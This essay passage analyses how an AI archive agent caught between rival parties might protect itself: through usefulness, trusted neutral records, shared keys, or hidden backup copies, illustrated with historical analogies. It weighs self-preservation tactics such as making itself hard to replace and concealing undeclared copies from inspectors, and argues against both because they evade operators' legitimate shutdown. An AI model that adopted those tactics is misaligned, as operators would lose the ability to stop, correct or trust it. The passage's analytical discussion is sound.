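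Usefulness has failed as protection before. In 1861 the Confederate states withheld their cotton, expecting Britain and France to need it badly enough to intervene in the American Civil War. British mills used up their stocks and bought from India and Egypt, and neither country intervened. Ketagalan Media's *From King Cotton to Managed Diffusion* (2026) concludes that leverage decays when it leads others to adapt. It describes Taiwan's position as more resilient in the short term because Taiwan isn't withholding anything, but adds that the erosion of such passive leverage is harder to control.

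A useful skill protects an agent more the longer others would take to replace it. Suppose the archive agent's cataloguing saves one of the rivals 300 dollars a day. If replacing that skill took two years, losing the agent would cost the rival 219,000 dollars, six times what it could save in a year by seizing the servers. If the rival could copy the skill in a day, it would lose only 300 dollars, too little for the skill to protect the agent.

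The agent would have to offer something that a copy can't provide, such as trust. Suppose both rivals use the archive to prove when they published a document. The archive is valuable to them for this only while neither controls the records, so a rival that openly seized it would have files that no court believed. Its usefulness therefore gives both rivals a reason to keep it neutral. Switzerland similarly hosts international organisations, which chose it partly because it takes no side.

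Trust does not protect the agent against secret changes, because a rival that rewrote the agent would inherit its reputation and could alter a few dates. The operators can make this harder by sending both rivals a digital fingerprint of the records every day, which would reveal any later alteration.

Ongoing relationships are also hard to copy. Readers who send corrections and librarians who know the operators won't automatically deal with a new owner. But these people mostly trust the operators, who could start again with different software, so the relationships help the archive more than this particular agent.

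The agent could also hold keys for others. Suppose five parties, including the agent, each hold part of a key to some confidential files. If any three parts are enough to open the files, losing the agent's part harms nobody, so nobody has much reason to protect the agent. If all five are necessary, everyone depends on the agent, but a single failed server could lock them all out, so sensible customers would require only three. Holding a key protects the agent only to the extent that it leaves others exposed, and those who notice will look for an alternative, as the British mills did. A store of valuable keys would also make the agent a target for thieves.

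The operators must always be able to do without the agent. If it made itself hard to replace so that they hesitated to switch it off, it would be protecting itself from the people entitled to stop it.

The archive agent's best way to be useful is to keep trusted records for both rivals, which fits the work it already does. This could make open seizure pointless. Even great skill at cataloguing adds almost nothing to the agent's safety.

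### Concealment

A state can hide its submarines but not itself, so the nearest precedent for an actor that hides itself comes from communities beyond a state's reach. One example is the Maroons of Jamaica, who had escaped from slavery and lived in the island's mountainous interior. British troops fought them for years without defeating them, partly because the Maroons knew the country and the soldiers often couldn't find them.

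In 1739 Britain recognised the freedom of the largest Maroon group and its right to its land. In return, the Maroons had to keep roads open to their main town, let British representatives live among them and hand over anyone who later escaped from slavery. In doing so, they gave up much of what had made them hard to find. When a new war broke out in 1795, Britain knew where they lived, and the following year it deported more than 500 of them to Nova Scotia.

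Hiding works only while nobody finds the hidden party and it needs nothing from those who don't know it exists. Software seems better suited to hiding than people are, because a stored copy takes up no visible space and looks much like other data. But the archive agent can't hide entirely and still meet its goal, because readers can't use an archive they can't find. At most, it could hide spare copies.

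Hidden copies would undermine any agreement that depends on inspection. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the agent has undeclared copies, and each inspection has a 20 per cent chance of finding any that exist. After ten clean inspections, the rival's estimate falls to about 0.6 per cent. If the copies are so well concealed that each inspection has only a 1 per cent chance of finding them, the estimate falls only to 4.5 per cent. An honest agent therefore gains less by opening its servers when agents in general can easily hide copies.

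If an inspection found an undeclared copy, the rival would have to ask how many more there were, and no agreed limit on servers would reassure it.

Recognition requires openness too. Whoever registers an agent needs to know which copies the registration covers, a court can't award damages for the loss of something its owner denies having, and a protector can't restore a copy it doesn't know about. Concealment doesn't combine well with threats either, since deterrence depends above all on communication, as Theatrum Belli's *Pax Atomica*, a review of a French book on deterrence, observes. An agent therefore has to choose between concealment and openness, because every copy it hides weakens its claim to be open about the rest.

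Whether to hide copies isn't really the agent's decision. A copy hidden from rivals may also be hidden from hosts and operators, and the people responsible for an agent can't stop or correct a copy they don't know about. A hidden copy might survive a rival's attack, but it would also survive a legitimate shutdown. The archive agent should have no undeclared copies, even if hiding some would make its lineage harder to destroy.

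Being open about what exists doesn't require disclosing everything. Passwords, negotiating limits and readers' personal data can stay private without misleading anyone about the agent's size. Other governments know roughly how many missile submarines France has, but not where they are on patrol. Similarly, the operators can tell the rivals that there is one backup copy and that only the operators can start it, without revealing where it is stored.
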